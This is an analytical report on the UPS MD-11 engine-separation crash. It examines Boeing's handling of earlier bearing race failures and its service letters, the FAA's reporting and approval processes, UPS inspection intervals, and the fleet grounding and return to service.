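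### What Boeing told the FAA about the cracked lug

Clifford Law Offices' *NTSB Hearings Reveal Boeing's Failure to Advise of Pylon Issues* (2026) gives a harsher account of the 2007 decision. The firm, which represents victims' families in lawsuits over the crash, says Boeing's safety review board concluded that an undetected bearing failure could damage the lugs. It also says Boeing may not have told the FAA or the airlines.

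This is compatible with Aviation Week's account, since a lug can be damaged without the joint failing. Engineers could accept that a broken race might crack one lug and still expect the other to hold the engine. Boeing referred to crack growth in its reasoning, so it had at least considered cracks in the lugs.

Melanie Violette, an FAA technical adviser on continued operational safety, testified that in the September 2007 case "there was an actual crack in the lug," but that this fact never entered the Boeing-FAA process. If it had, she said, the safety decision "might very well have been different."

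Boeing's explanation that a lug crack would hardly grow doesn't necessarily contradict this, because an FAA engineer could have read it without realizing that anyone had found a crack. Engineers routinely calculate the growth of a hypothetical crack to decide when inspections should begin. The explanation would be much less alarming to an engineer who thought it described such a calculation.

The FAA has an interest in this testimony, because its inaction is easier to defend if Boeing failed to pass on the information. But Shannon Deckard, UPS's director of quality assurance, gave a similar account, saying that knowing about damage to the lug or its hole would have heightened UPS's concerns. Both witnesses spoke with hindsight about what they would have done, and neither the FAA nor UPS can show that it would have acted in 2007.

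Boeing's handling of the individual airplanes is firmer evidence because it predates the crash. In 2002, Boeing recommended replacing the broken bearing immediately and the entire mount at the airplane's next heavy maintenance visit. In 2007, it recommended another new mount. Boeing evidently considered lug damage serious enough to justify a large repair on an affected airplane, but it did not conclude that the rest of the fleet needed a mandatory search for it.

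Boeing also appears to have seen no immediate danger in 2002, since its recommendations allowed the airplane to fly with the bent lug until the next major maintenance visit. Replacing damaged structure is normal maintenance and does not by itself mean that an engineer expects a crash.

### The redesigned bearing and the service letters

After the 2007 case and earlier incidents, Boeing redesigned the bearing to remove the groove where the cracks had started, but the change helped only airplanes fitted with the new part.

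Boeing told MD-11 operators about the problem in a service letter in May 2008 and in a revised one in February 2011.

Boeing's 2008 letter described only the September 2007 failure, according to Aviation Week. Boeing did not mention that mechanics had found a cracked lug on the same airplane. It wrote that current inspections "are sufficient" to detect a complete failure of the race. It also recommended that operators install the new bearings and update their manuals.

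According to Insurance Journal, however, Boeing did not add the information about the redesigned bearing until 2011. Boeing may have announced the new design in 2008 and described it in more detail in 2011. The date matters because Boeing learned of three more failures within nine months of the first letter, and airlines that already knew about a better bearing would have had more reason to install it.

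Those reports prompted the revised letter, which Boeing dated February 7, 2011. Besides describing the four failures and the new bearing, the letter covered three points, according to the NTSB's January 2026 update:

- Boeing had determined that the failure "would not result in a safety of flight condition."
- Mechanics were to check the bearing during the existing general and detailed visual inspections of the mount, normally every 60 months.
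- Boeing had changed the maintenance manual to include a check for a race sticking out beyond the lugs.

Boeing again left the lug damage out of the letter, according to Aviation Week. By then it knew of two cases of bent lugs and one of a cracked lug. An airline engineer who knew only about the broken races could see a worn part that mechanics would eventually replace, and miss that the failure could spread to the parts holding the engine on.

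David Springer, UPS's senior director of engineering, told the hearing that Boeing's letters made the problem sound "almost benign," according to NTD. UPS has a reason to emphasize this, since it took no further action after reading the 2011 letter. But an engineer could reasonably give great weight to Boeing's statement that the failure did not threaten flight safety. Boeing held the design data and had received reports from several airlines, which gave it a view of the whole fleet that no single airline had.

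The wording about inspections was also confusing. In a submission to the NTSB quoted by Insurance Journal, UPS's maintenance contractor, ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, summarized Boeing as writing that the existing inspection intervals and requirements for the mount were sufficient but that changes to the requirements for the bearing "were warranted." The two statements are consistent if Boeing meant that mechanics should keep inspecting the mount at the same intervals but look specifically at the bearing. But an airline could take the word "sufficient" to mean that nothing needed to change.

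According to the NTSB, Boeing's 2011 letter described a more specific check at the normal 60-month interval. NTD reported that Boeing's letters recommended more frequent inspections, but the NTSB's description of the 2011 letter does not support that.

The advice on replacement was weak too. Under the 2011 letter, an operator could keep using a bearing of the old design until it found a problem, and could then legally install another of the same design. Installing the new design was most useful before the old bearing cracked, but the letter gave airlines little reason to do that.

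UPS says it heard nothing more from Boeing about bearing failures after 2011, according to Insurance Journal. If that is correct, Boeing did not update operators in 2017 when it learned of the deformed lug, the fourth case of lug damage known to the company. Six years earlier, Boeing had told operators that the problem did not affect flight safety.

### Did McDonnell Douglas call the failures a safety-of-flight condition in 1980?

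In January 2026, former FAA and NTSB investigator Jeff Guzzetti said that McDonnell Douglas had identified bearing race failures as a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 service bulletin. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Guzzetti was surprised that Boeing did not do the same in 2011.

Guzzetti probably had in mind McDonnell Douglas' *DC-10 Service Bulletin 54-48*, the February 26, 1980 revision of a bulletin from October 1975. It deals with the bearing at the rear of the DC-10's wing pylons and does not contain the phrase "safety of flight".

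By the time of the bulletin, seven airlines had reported 11 cases of cracked bearings, on airplanes with 1,500 to 8,000 flight hours. McDonnell Douglas warned in the bulletin that flying with a cracked bearing "could result in additional damage to the wing/pylon aft attach structure," a warning that is missing from Boeing's later letters. Mechanics who found such damage were to enlarge the hole in the mount and fit an oversize bearing, up to 0.030 inches larger than standard.

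So the DC-10's manufacturer had recognized by 1980 that a cracked bearing could damage the surrounding structure. Guzzetti's criticism is partly right, even though the quoted phrase does not match this bulletin.

The bulletin is weaker evidence about the MD-11's race. McDonnell Douglas proposed a bearing with a thicker ball, made from a metal that could stretch more before breaking, which suggests it was mainly worried about cracks in the ball. Boeing later removed a groove from the race instead. The DC-10 bearings also cracked much earlier in the airplanes' lives. At N259UP's average of 4.4 hours per flight, even the MD-11 with only 6,058 flights would have flown more than 26,000 hours.

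McDonnell Douglas changed its advice on the replacement from "optional" to "recommended" in the 1980 revision of the bulletin, but operators could still do the work at their convenience. The FAA's approval of the bulletin did not by itself make the replacement mandatory.

The bulletin also shows why an airline might put off replacing a bearing that seemed to work. McDonnell Douglas estimated that the job would take about 130 hours of labor per airplane:

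56 hours to gain access + 2 hours to replace the bearings + 72 hours to close up = 130 hours

Only 2 of the 130 hours were for the replacement itself, and the estimate did not include removing and reinstalling the engines. The MD-11's figures may have differed, but its bearing was also deep inside the joint. An airline had a strong reason to wait until other work required removing the pylon, unless the manufacturer or the FAA explained why waiting was dangerous.

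A program to replace cracked bearings also led to the maintenance that caused the 1979 crash of American Airlines Flight 191, although bearing failure did not cause the crash. American's mechanics damaged the DC-10's mount while carrying out Bulletin 54-48 and another bulletin on the forward bearings, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10*.

### How a report could lead to an FAA order

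Before issuing an airworthiness directive, the FAA must find that an unsafe condition exists and is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The FAA could learn of a broken bearing directly from an airline or repair station, or through Boeing. Both routes existed throughout the 20 years of MD-11 bearing failures, but neither gave the FAA complete information about them.

#### Reports from airlines

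FedEx filed a service difficulty report (SDR) with the FAA in August 2007 after finding a broken bearing race. Boeing approved replacing that bearing as a major repair, but investigators found no evidence that Boeing knew the old one had broken. It is possible that no one connected the report to the FAA with the repair request to Boeing.

A single SDR rarely shows whether a problem is spreading through a fleet. Analysts need to find similar reports, and witnesses said that inconsistent part names and codes make this difficult. People might call the same part a spherical bearing, a monoball or a pylon attachment. Airlines also classify parts by numbered chapters, 54 for pylons and 57 for wings, so a report about a joint between the two could fall under either. A search for one name or code may miss half of a small group of reports.

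Boeing told the hearing that it had not routinely used the SDR database to look for trends because it doubted the quality of the data. Boeing is now reviewing with regulators how to improve this, according to Air Data News. Its doubts were understandable, but the database held information that Boeing lacked. The FAA knew of two failures that Boeing had not learned about through other channels, and even a simple search might have turned up the 2007 FedEx report.

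The FAA's information was also incomplete, as it knew about only four of the ten failures. NTSB member Tom Chapman said all ten should have been reported to the agency. FAA officials replied that four failures spread over years would not have been enough to show a trend.

Four reports are a weak basis for estimating how often a part fails, because the FAA would also need to know how many bearings were in service and how long each had been flying. But the number of reports needed for action should depend on how dangerous the failure could be, and a single cracked part in an engine mount might deserve an investigation. The FAA's answer makes sense only if the failures were minor, as Boeing had mistakenly concluded.

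Weak reporting had also contributed to the earlier crash of American Airlines Flight 191, a DC-10. Continental Airlines damaged two pylons while reinstalling engines in December 1978 and February 1979, and mechanics heard the metal break. Continental treated both cases as its own maintenance mistakes and did not report them to McDonnell Douglas or the FAA. American was using a similar procedure. After the crash, the NTSB's recommendations included better collection of service difficulty information.

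#### Reports through Boeing

Boeing must report certain defects to the FAA, including a "significant aircraft primary structural defect or failure" caused by a condition such as fatigue or corrosion. In 2005, Boeing and the FAA signed an agreement on how the company's continued operational safety (COS) program would work. A problem that Boeing classified as a COS event went to its internal safety review board and then to the FAA.

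The first step gave Boeing a great deal of influence, because its staff decided which problems entered the process. Investigators found no evidence that Boeing had put the 2002 failure through a COS review. The failure predated the 2005 agreement, but the rule on serious structural defects did not depend on that agreement, and the bent lug was a principal structural element (PSE).

Rohr had not classified the bearing as a principal structural element (PSE), so a report of a broken race did not automatically suggest damage to critical structure. AVweb's guest post says that the lugs were also classified as secondary, but Aviation Week reports that they were PSEs and were among the 104 MD-11 elements covered by Boeing's 2014 inspection request. The guest post seems to apply the bearing's classification to the lugs by mistake.

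A part counts as a principal structural element (PSE) if it helps carry important flight or ground loads and its fatigue failure could be catastrophic. The bearing clearly met the first condition, since load between the wing and the rear of the pylon passed through it. Rohr and later Boeing erred on the second by treating the bearing's failure as something the lugs could withstand.

Boeing now says that the bearing should have been a PSE from the start and that its failure could create an unsafe condition, according to STAT Times' *NTSB hearing reveals prior warnings before fatal UPS MD-11 crash* (2026). The article relies heavily on Clifford Law Offices, but its account of the mistake fits Violette's testimony that officials misunderstood how severe a bearing failure could be.

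#### Two failures in one case

When Boeing learned of the later UPS failure, it added the failure to the September 2007 case instead of opening a new one. The 2005 agreement allowed this. So Boeing's COS records contained one case covering two failures, although the company had received five reports of broken races by February 2009.

Combining similar failures into one case lets engineers study them together, but it can also hide a pattern from anyone who counts cases. A second case would have shown the FAA that the problem had come back, and it would have given Boeing's board a clear occasion to re-examine its earlier conclusion. Under the current process, similar failures would produce separate cases, which could prompt the FAA to start its own review.

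This kind of signal is valuable because the FAA receives so many reports. By Brian Knaup's figures, Boeing sends about 4,000 COS reports a year, or about 16 per working day, and only one in every 40 to 80 leads to an airworthiness directive. FAA staff probably cannot investigate each report from scratch, so they must rely on Boeing's description of a problem to decide which reports need the most attention.

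Many reports may describe minor defects, several may concern the same problem, and airlines can fix some faults without an order, so the low share of reports that lead to directives is not evidence of a bad system. Knaup's figures describe current practice, which may differ from practice in 2007. But they show how easily a case could be overlooked among thousands of others once Boeing had marked it as no threat to safety.

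Boeing's conclusion that broken bearing races were harmless was the main obstacle to a directive. More reports would have made broken races look more common, but the FAA could still have accepted that conclusion. A clear report that broken races were bending and cracking lugs would have challenged it. Boeing had that information by 2009, but the FAA's files seem to have contained mostly the less alarming part of it.

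#### Boeing's missing records

Boeing cannot fully explain its decisions because it no longer has complete records of the seven failures it knew about. The analysis of the 2002 failure is among the missing documents. Aviation Week says that analysis masked the significance of the later failures, but without the document, nobody can check which loads Boeing assumed or whether it considered damage to both lugs.

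Scott Hirsch, Boeing's senior director of fleet operations, could not explain at the hearing why the company had put only some of the failures through the COS process. "I don't understand the decision protocol that they used," he said. He added that Boeing would report all of those incidents today.

The missing records matter because a manufacturer that receives a new report needs to know why it considered the last reported problem safe. Otherwise its engineers may repeat an old conclusion without seeing the assumptions behind it or noticing that new evidence contradicts them. Boeing learned of another deformed lug in 2017, 15 years after the first report, and its witnesses could not show that anyone had compared the two.

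Reporting every failure would have helped, but the September 2007 case shows that it might not have been enough. Boeing classified that failure as a COS event, its safety review board considered it, and the FAA received the conclusion. This process was supposed to identify dangerous defects, yet Boeing still concluded that a bearing failure that had occurred alongside a cracked lug did not threaten flight safety.

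## Why did maintenance and inspections not find the damage?

Mechanics last inspected N259UP's left aft mount on October 28, 2021, four years and a week before the crash. UPS required them to look for corrosion, not for signs of a broken bearing. Mechanics greased the bearing 17 days before the crash, but this was not an inspection. The special inspection, which could have found cracks invisible to the eye, was not due for about another 8,000 flights.

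### The airplane's maintenance record

N259UP was in heavy maintenance from September 3 to October 18, 2025, according to Flying Magazine. It had gone to San Antonio with a cracked fuel tank, and mechanics also found corrosion along two structural beams in the fuselage. The plane was in the hangar for six weeks, but no inspection of the aft pylon mount was due. The only work on the mount that the NTSB's preliminary report lists for that period is the lubrication, on the last day.

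The table gives the tasks and limits from that report. Due dates for the next lubrication and visual inspections run from the date mechanics last did them. For the special inspections, which nobody had done, the last column gives the limit minus the 21,043 cycles the airplane had flown.

| Task | Limit | Last done | Next due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lubrication of the pylon's bearings and thrust links | 24 months or 4,800 flight hours | October 18, 2025 | By October 2027 |
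| General visual inspection of the mount | 72 months | October 28, 2021 | October 2027 |
| Detailed visual inspection of the mount | 72 months | October 28, 2021 | October 2027 |
| Special inspection of the wing clevis support | 28,000 cycles | Never | After 6,957 more cycles |
| Special inspection of the lugs | 29,200 cycles | Never | After 8,157 more cycles |

NTD reported that the next detailed inspection was roughly 7,000 flights away, which matches the clevis inspection, not the lug inspection. At its lifetime average of about 620 flights a year, N259UP would have reached the clevis inspection in another 11 years and the lug inspection in 13, when it would have been 47 years old. UPS was already planning to phase out its MD-11s, so it would probably have retired the airplane before either inspection.

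Mechanics went to the joint more often to lubricate it than for any inspection. At an average of about 2,700 flight hours a year, the airplane would have reached the 4,800-hour lubrication limit in about 21 months. But a mechanic can probably grease the joint without seeing the race.

The damage was probably well advanced when mechanics last greased the bearing. At its average rate, the airplane would have made only about 29 flights between then and the crash. The NTSB's staff believe the race broke before the lugs cracked. If so, the race had probably already split by the time of that greasing, because the cracks in the lugs also needed time to grow.

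### What a mechanic could see

ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, UPS's maintenance contractor, did the 2021 inspections with the pylon still on the wing, according to AVweb. An NTSB photograph of an intact mount shows the arms of the wing clevis in front of and behind the lugs, blocking the view of the bearing. A mechanic can see the ends of the race, if at all, only through the narrow gaps between the clevis and the lugs.

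Taking the clevis away would not have exposed the earliest damage, because the cracks in both the race and the lugs began on hidden surfaces. The stages of damage would therefore have looked very different to someone inspecting the mount by eye:

| Stage of damage | Visible with the pylon on the wing? |
|---|---|
| Crack on the inside of the race | No |
| Race split, with both halves still flush with the lugs | Probably not |
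| Halves of the race sticking out of the lugs | Yes, to someone looking between the clevis and the lugs |
| Small fatigue cracks in the lugs | Probably not |

A visual inspection had a good chance of finding the problem only after the halves of the race had moved. According to Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* (2026), UPS told the NTSB that N259UP's maintenance records showed no such movement, and that testimony at the hearing had established that a bearing could fail without it. The point about testimony is stronger, because the records probably wouldn't have shown movement even if it had occurred. Nobody had inspected the mount for four years, and UPS had not asked mechanics to look for movement when they inspected it.

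UPS said at the hearing that it could have inspected the bearings every day without detecting a failure. Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, ruled the question speculative, WAVE/WKYT reported. A Boeing engineer's testimony gives UPS some support. When UPS asked why airlines could not fly their grounded MD-11s to other airports, the engineer said that if a bearing had failed, nobody could have verified whether the lugs were damaged too.

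However, inspectors found displaced races on three of UPS's other MD-11s soon after the crash. The damage was visible, but UPS's regular program had not caught it. The races may have moved after the last scheduled inspections of those airplanes, or mechanics may have overlooked the displacement. NTSB member John DeLeeuw questioned UPS closely about the three airplanes. He said of the fractures reported in earlier years, "We had something there, we just didn't do anything about it."

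### Six years between inspections

In its 2007 safety decision, Boeing relied on a mechanic looking at the mount every 30 months, alternating between two visual inspections that were each due every 60 months. UPS did each inspection every 72 months. On N259UP, it did both on the same day, so the second added little to the first.

The table shows when mechanics would next have looked at N259UP's mount under different schedules, counting from October 2021.

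| Schedule | Next look at the mount | Flights between looks |
|---|---|---|
| Every 60 months, with the two inspections alternating | April 2024 | About 1,550 |
| Every 60 months, with both together | October 2026 | About 3,100 |
| Every 72 months, with both together (UPS) | October 2027 | About 3,700 |

UPS's extra 12 months made no difference, since a 60-month inspection would also have come after the crash. Alternating the inspections could have made a difference, because a mechanic would have looked at the mount in April 2024, about 18 months before the accident. But if the detailed inspection had taken place in October 2021, the April 2024 one would have been the general inspection, in which a mechanic only looks over the area for obvious damage. The airplane also made roughly 950 more flights after April 2024, and the race may have split or moved during those flights.

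Neither the NTSB's preliminary report nor its January update explains how UPS arrived at 72 months. An interval longer than Boeing's 60 months is not in itself a violation, because US airlines run their own maintenance programs under FAA oversight and can get approval for longer intervals if their experience supports them. Boeing's 2011 letter also described 60 months only as the normal interval. UPS told the NTSB that it had followed every maintenance program that Boeing and the FAA required.

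Boeing's safety argument depended on how often operators inspected the mount. By 2021, at least one large operator was inspecting it less than half as often as Boeing had assumed.

### How the check for a broken race stayed out of the schedule

Boeing's maintenance manual for the MD-11 explains how to do each task. A separate maintenance planning document lists the tasks and how often they are due. Airlines build their own schedules from this document, and mechanics carry out the tasks on those schedules. A mechanic may therefore never use a procedure that appears only in the manual.

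Boeing put the check for a displaced race in the manual but never added it to the planning document, according to UPS's submission to the NTSB, quoted in Insurance Journal. In slides for the hearing, UPS said it had adopted Boeing's changes to the manual after the 2008 service letter. But UPS did not change its own maintenance program, so no scheduled task required the check.

Chris Hentz, a vice president of ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, told the NTSB that UPS required mechanics to check only for corrosion. A mechanic checking for corrosion looks for pitting, discolored metal and damaged paint. To find a broken race, the mechanic had to notice that a steel ring was not flush with the lug around it, even if all the metal was clean.

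#### UPS's review of the letters

UPS's engineers reviewed the 2008 letter and the 2011 revision, and both times decided that the airline's inspections did not need to change. According to Fox Business, UPS took the unchanged planning document as a sign that Boeing saw no need for more maintenance tasks.

David Springer of UPS testified that the airline's inspection program had been adequate because it followed the planning document, according to Rosenblatt's Seattle Times report, *Boeing-maintained plane flaw found 10 other times, NTSB finds*. Neither the program nor the planning document required anyone to replace the race during normal inspections, and Springer said that "it would have flown to failure."

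Airlines let many parts run until they fail, which makes sense if the failure is harmless and easy to notice. For example, they can replace a reading light after it burns out. A broken race could damage the lugs, and the break could be invisible from outside. But Boeing had told airlines that such a break was harmless, and UPS treated it that way.

Greg Raiff, who owns several aviation maintenance companies, defended UPS's approach in Newsday (2026), saying he would not expect an airline to add inspections that the manufacturer's maintenance program did not include. Boeing, however, described its manuals and planning documents as recommendations in its submission and said that operators were responsible for maintaining their own fleets.

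UPS had enough information to add the check. The 2011 letter described what a broken race looked like and proposed looking for one during existing inspections, which would have added little work. One of the failures that led to the revised letter had occurred on a UPS airplane, so the airline knew of the problem from its own fleet.

But UPS also had reasons to leave its program unchanged. Boeing had twice told it that the failure did not threaten flight safety, and had not mentioned lug damage. According to the NTSB's January update, the 2011 letter stated that inspection of the bearing "would be included" in the visual inspections of the mount. An airline engineer could have taken this to mean that Boeing would revise the planning document, and waited for the revision, which Boeing never issued.

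#### What the mechanics knew

Mechanics told investigators they did not know about the 2011 letter. "I have never heard of that until now," one mechanic at ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace said, according to interview transcripts quoted by Insurance Journal.

This is not evidence that the mechanic did poor work, because UPS's engineers had not turned the letter's advice into instructions. The people who worked on the mount therefore had no particular reason to look for a displaced race. A mechanic who noticed a slightly protruding ring might not have known that it meant the bearing had broken, or that anyone wanted a report.

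### Why the lugs were classed as critical and the bearing was not

An FAA rule, 14 CFR 25.571, requires manufacturers of large airplanes such as the MD-11 to show that fatigue, corrosion or accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the airplane's service life. Aviation Week cites section 29.751 and AVweb's guest post cites 29.571, but Part 29 is for helicopters, and the NTSB's hearing agenda refers to Part 25.

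The manufacturer uses the crack-growth analysis of each PSE to set inspections or a limit on the part's life. A common way to set the time between inspections is:

interval = (flights until the crack is critical − flights until it is detectable) ÷ safety factor

As an invented example, suppose an instrument could detect a crack after 20,000 flights and the part could fail after 32,000. With a safety factor of 3, airlines would have to inspect the part every 4,000 flights, which would give them about three chances to find the crack. A real analysis also has to set a threshold, the age at which the first inspection is due.

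Rohr had classed the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements (PSEs), so only the lugs got a special inspection.

At the hearing, Boeing described the bearing as an interface that lets the pylon move slightly under load. On that view, the lugs must not break, but a broken race only makes the joint work badly, because the ball, bolt and lugs still hold the pylon to the wing.

This left out the effect of a broken race on the lugs. Flying Magazine reported testimony that neither Boeing nor the FAA knew of a possible problem with the bearing when the FAA certified the MD-11 in 1990. But McDonnell Douglas had warned in its 1980 DC-10 bulletin that a cracked bearing could damage the structure around it. That warning was just as relevant to the MD-11.

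An FAA witness told the hearing that the bearing "should be considered a PSE" because of its effect on the lugs, and STAT Times reported that Boeing now agrees. But WDRB (2026) reported in July that Boeing had not reclassified the bearing. Both reports could be right if Boeing has accepted that the old classification was wrong but has not yet formally changed it.

It is less clear how much a different classification would have helped. The lugs were PSEs, yet the original schedule did not require their first special inspection until 19,900 flights. If Rohr had calculated a similar life for the race, the first inspection would have come too late for every earlier failure whose age is known, since the oldest of those airplanes had made 13,650 flights.

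The classification would probably have mattered more for how people treated the failures. A broken race would have counted as a failure of critical structure, even if the mechanic saw no damage to the lugs. It would also have shown that the life calculated for the part was wrong. Boeing and the FAA would have had a much stronger reason to shorten the inspection interval or order airlines to replace the bearings.

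### The extension from 19,900 to 29,260 flights

In 2014, Boeing asked the FAA to let airlines wait longer before the first special inspections of 104 principal structural elements on the MD-11, including the lugs, according to Aviation Week. The FAA agreed, and the threshold for the lugs rose from 19,900 cycles to 29,260, an increase of 47 percent.

Accounts of the change differ slightly. Newsday dates the request to 2015, perhaps because the FAA's review continued into that year. The NTSB gives the new limit as 29,200 cycles, but the difference of 60 cycles does not affect N259UP. Flying Magazine gives the original limit as 2,900, probably a misprint.

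#### Boeing's case for the change

Boeing wanted airlines to be able to do more of their major maintenance tasks during the same visit, so that airplanes would spend less time out of service. Inspecting less often can also improve safety when an inspection requires mechanics to take a joint apart, because the work can damage parts. For example, American Airlines' mechanics damaged Flight 191's pylon while they had it off the wing to work on its bearings. Newsday does not list this safety benefit among Boeing's reasons.

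For technical support, Boeing used a calculation of the parts' fatigue life based on data from the MD-11's original certification. Such a calculation can be sound for a lug with an intact bearing but greatly overestimate the life of a lug whose bearing race has broken.

The September 2007 case shows how large the gap could be. That airplane had a broken race and a cracked lug after 6,058 flights. If mechanics had not noticed the damage by eye, the first special inspection of the lugs would have been due after this many more flights:

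Original limit: 19,900 − 6,058 = 13,842

New limit: 29,260 − 6,058 = 23,202

At N259UP's average rate, these flights would have taken about 22 and 37 years. Even the original limit was therefore far too long to protect an airplane whose race broke early. Boeing relied on visual inspections to protect such an airplane, both before and after the change.

By 2014, Boeing had received five reports of broken races, on airplanes with between 6,058 and 13,650 flights. None of them had reached the limit Boeing was asking to raise. "My point is, you didn't even get to 19,900 cycles," Homendy told the hearing. Newsday reported seven broken races, which appears to be the total Boeing knew of by the time of the crash.

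Justin Konopaske, Boeing's director of airframe service engineering, said the company should have shared what it knew about the failures when it applied. He could not say whether Boeing's engineers had considered them, because the company lacked the records.

#### Why the FAA agreed

The FAA approved the request after a month's review without asking for more information, according to Newsday. If its staff considered all 104 parts in that month, they averaged about five per working day. They could not have repeated the calculations for each part in that time, so they had to depend heavily on Boeing's.

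An FAA witness confirmed that the agency relies on the applicant for the data behind such requests. The agency also considers problems in service, including continued operational safety (COS) reports. But Boeing had marked the only COS case on the MD-11's bearings as no threat to safety, so an FAA engineer who checked the file would have found little cause for alarm.

Homendy argued that the FAA should have asked more questions anyway, because it knew that Boeing had sent airlines a service letter about the bearings and had reported two failures. She also did not understand why the FAA had accepted certification data from about 30 years earlier without asking for more tests. The data's age mattered less than the fact that airplanes in service had since shown damage the original analysis did not predict.

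The request covered the lugs, which were principal structural elements (PSEs), so the FAA relied on Boeing's analysis even for parts in the most critical class. AVweb's guest post nevertheless suggests that the request met less resistance because the bearing had a lower safety classification.

### Would the original limit have prevented the crash?

When N259UP crashed, it was 1,143 cycles past the original special inspection limit of 19,900 cycles. At its average rate, it would have reached that limit around January 2024, so the old schedule would have required UPS to complete the inspection by then.

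That inspection would have been the best chance to find the damage. Mechanics would probably have had to open the joint to reach the metal around the holes, and they could hardly have missed a race that had already split.

The result of a lug inspection would have depended on when UPS did it. Airlines prefer to do large jobs during heavy maintenance. N259UP had its last major inspection in October 2021, after roughly 18,500 flights, and the next was not due until 2027. UPS might therefore have inspected the lugs in October 2021, a little early, instead of taking the airplane out of service again two years later.

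An inspection in 2021 would have taken place about 2,500 flights before the crash. The race may still have been intact then, or it may have split without yet cracking the lugs, as on the earlier airplane with the 0.027-inch gap. If mechanics had found an intact race and uncracked lugs on N259UP, they would have had no reason to replace the old bearing, and the airplane would have returned to service with the grooved race still in its left mount.

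## What happened to the other MD-11s and DC-10s?

Every MD-11 stopped flying within four days of the crash, and the FAA grounded the DC-10s six days later. UPS found displaced bearing races on three of its 26 remaining MD-11s and retired the whole fleet. FedEx installed redesigned bearings and resumed MD-11 flights on May 10, 2026.

### The orders to stop flying

UPS grounded its MD-11s on November 7, 2025, on Boeing's recommendation, according to the NTSB's preliminary report. The only other airlines still flying the type were FedEx and Western Global, a small cargo carrier in Florida, according to FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet*. Both airlines also stopped flying it.

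On November 8, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, which airlines had to follow, unlike Boeing's advice. The order, published as *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), barred each MD-11 from flying until its operator had inspected it and made any necessary repairs by an FAA-approved method. The FAA did not approve a method until May 2026, so the order grounded the MD-11 for six months.

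The FAA found that the unsafe condition was likely to exist or develop in other MD-11s, although investigators had not yet established why the engine came off. The FAA had not issued such an order after four earlier reports of broken races. This time an engine had separated and people had died, and the FAA judged the danger too urgent to wait for public comments.

The FAA estimated that the order affected 109 US-registered airplanes, but the three airlines had only about 69 between them:

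26 (UPS) + 29 (FedEx) + 14 (Western Global) = 69

The other 40 or so were probably in storage or retired.

On November 14, the FAA replaced the order with one that also covered the DC-10 and the MD-10, a DC-10 freighter with a modernized cockpit. The new order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), had the same title and requirements as the old one. The FAA added the older models because their engine-pylon structure was similar to the MD-11's. It did not cite any DC-10 bearing failures, although McDonnell Douglas had reported 11 cracked DC-10 bearings by 1980.

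The addition raised the FAA's estimate by 58 airplanes, to 167, but few of them were flying. An automated summary of Flightradar24 data by AllMind AI puts the number at about eight. Their operators were 10 Tanker, which fights wildfires from the air; Omega Air, which refuels military aircraft; the Orbis Flying Eye Hospital; and the Bolivian airline TAB Cargo. At least one had a Bolivian registration, so the FAA's total did not include it.

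### What the inspections found

According to AVweb, NTSB staff told the May hearing that inspections after the crash had found displaced races on three UPS MD-11s and one DC-10. A CNN story carried by KEYT also cites an NTSB count of three UPS airplanes and one other.

Press accounts differ on the damage to the three UPS airplanes. Aviation Week says the races were fractured, while Rosenblatt reports only that they had shifted and might have cracked or broken. Flying Magazine instead reports cracks in the lugs.

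The NTSB staff's account is the most authoritative, and it describes the races, not the lugs. The races had very probably broken too, because an intact race curves around the ball, which a bolt holds in the wing clevis, and so cannot easily slide out by itself. Flying Magazine may have confused the findings with testimony, given the same day, that a failed bearing weakens the lugs. None of these accounts shows that the three airplanes' lugs were undamaged.

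Several operators found cracks in the engine attachments, according to Flying Magazine's report on the first day of the hearing. FedEx, which had the largest MD-11 fleet, told its employees that it had found none.

#### How common was the defect?

Three of 26 airplanes is about 12 percent. Including N259UP, it is four of 27, or 15 percent. Each airplane has two aft mounts, one under each wing, so if each of the three had one displaced race, about 6 percent of the mounts (3 of 52) were affected.

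These percentages are only a rough guide to other MD-11s because the counts are small. If UPS's 26 airplanes were a random sample of similar MD-11s, the true share could plausibly be between 2 and 30 percent.

Even so, the result shows that routine maintenance was missing broken races. Investigators had traced only ten earlier failures, found by mechanics across the whole MD-11 fleet over 20 years. UPS then found three more in a single round of inspections. Others may have split without moving.

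Lee reported that all three airplanes, like N259UP, had General Electric CF6 engines. This could mean that engine type affects the risk, but it could easily be a coincidence if most of UPS's MD-11s had CF6 engines.

FedEx reported better results. By early May it had removed 16 bearings and found one that was beginning to separate but had not cracked, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*. FedEx said that since 2008 it had done some inspection and other work on the pylons at every C check, a heavy maintenance visit that takes place about every two years. It replaced bearings that showed early wear, and in one case it replaced a lug.

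Those checks may explain the difference, since UPS inspected the mount only every six years. But the difference could also be due to chance. If three broken races were distributed at random among the two airlines' 55 airplanes, with no more than one on each, the probability that all three would be at UPS is:

26/55 × 25/54 × 24/53 ≈ 10 percent

FedEx also had an interest in reporting good results, because it was waiting for permission to fly the airplanes again. It had found three broken races in its own airplanes between 2020 and 2022.

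### The conditions for flying again

On May 11, the FAA announced it had approved Boeing's procedure for getting the MD-11 flying again, according to Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review*. Neither the FAA nor Boeing gave an inspection interval in its statement. Boeing said only that it had sent operators inspection instructions.

The most detailed public account comes from FedEx managers, who described the planned procedure to employees on May 6, a few days before the FAA's announcement. FreightWaves, which listened to the meeting, reported three main requirements:

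- Mechanics install a bearing whose race has no lubrication groove and is thicker at its outer edge.
- Technicians inspect it every 450 flight cycles, using eddy current and ultrasonic tests.
- Mechanics replace the bearing every 4,000 cycles.

Flying Magazine also gave the 450-cycle interval in its report on the hearing, after the FAA had approved the procedure, so the figure is probably right. Aviation Week confirms the new bearings and more frequent inspections but gives no numbers. The 4,000-cycle limit comes only from FedEx's account.

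At N259UP's average of 620 flights a year, technicians would inspect each bearing eight times, about once every nine months, before replacing it after about six and a half years. The lowest known cycle count at which a race was found broken is 6,058, about 50 percent above the new limit. That race was probably of the old, grooved design, so the real margin may be larger.

The tests can also find damage that a mechanic cannot see. In an ultrasonic inspection, a probe sends high-frequency sound into the metal and detects echoes from cracks. FedEx's engineers had developed probes in November to find early fatigue on the inner surfaces of the bearing, where the cracks on N259UP had started.

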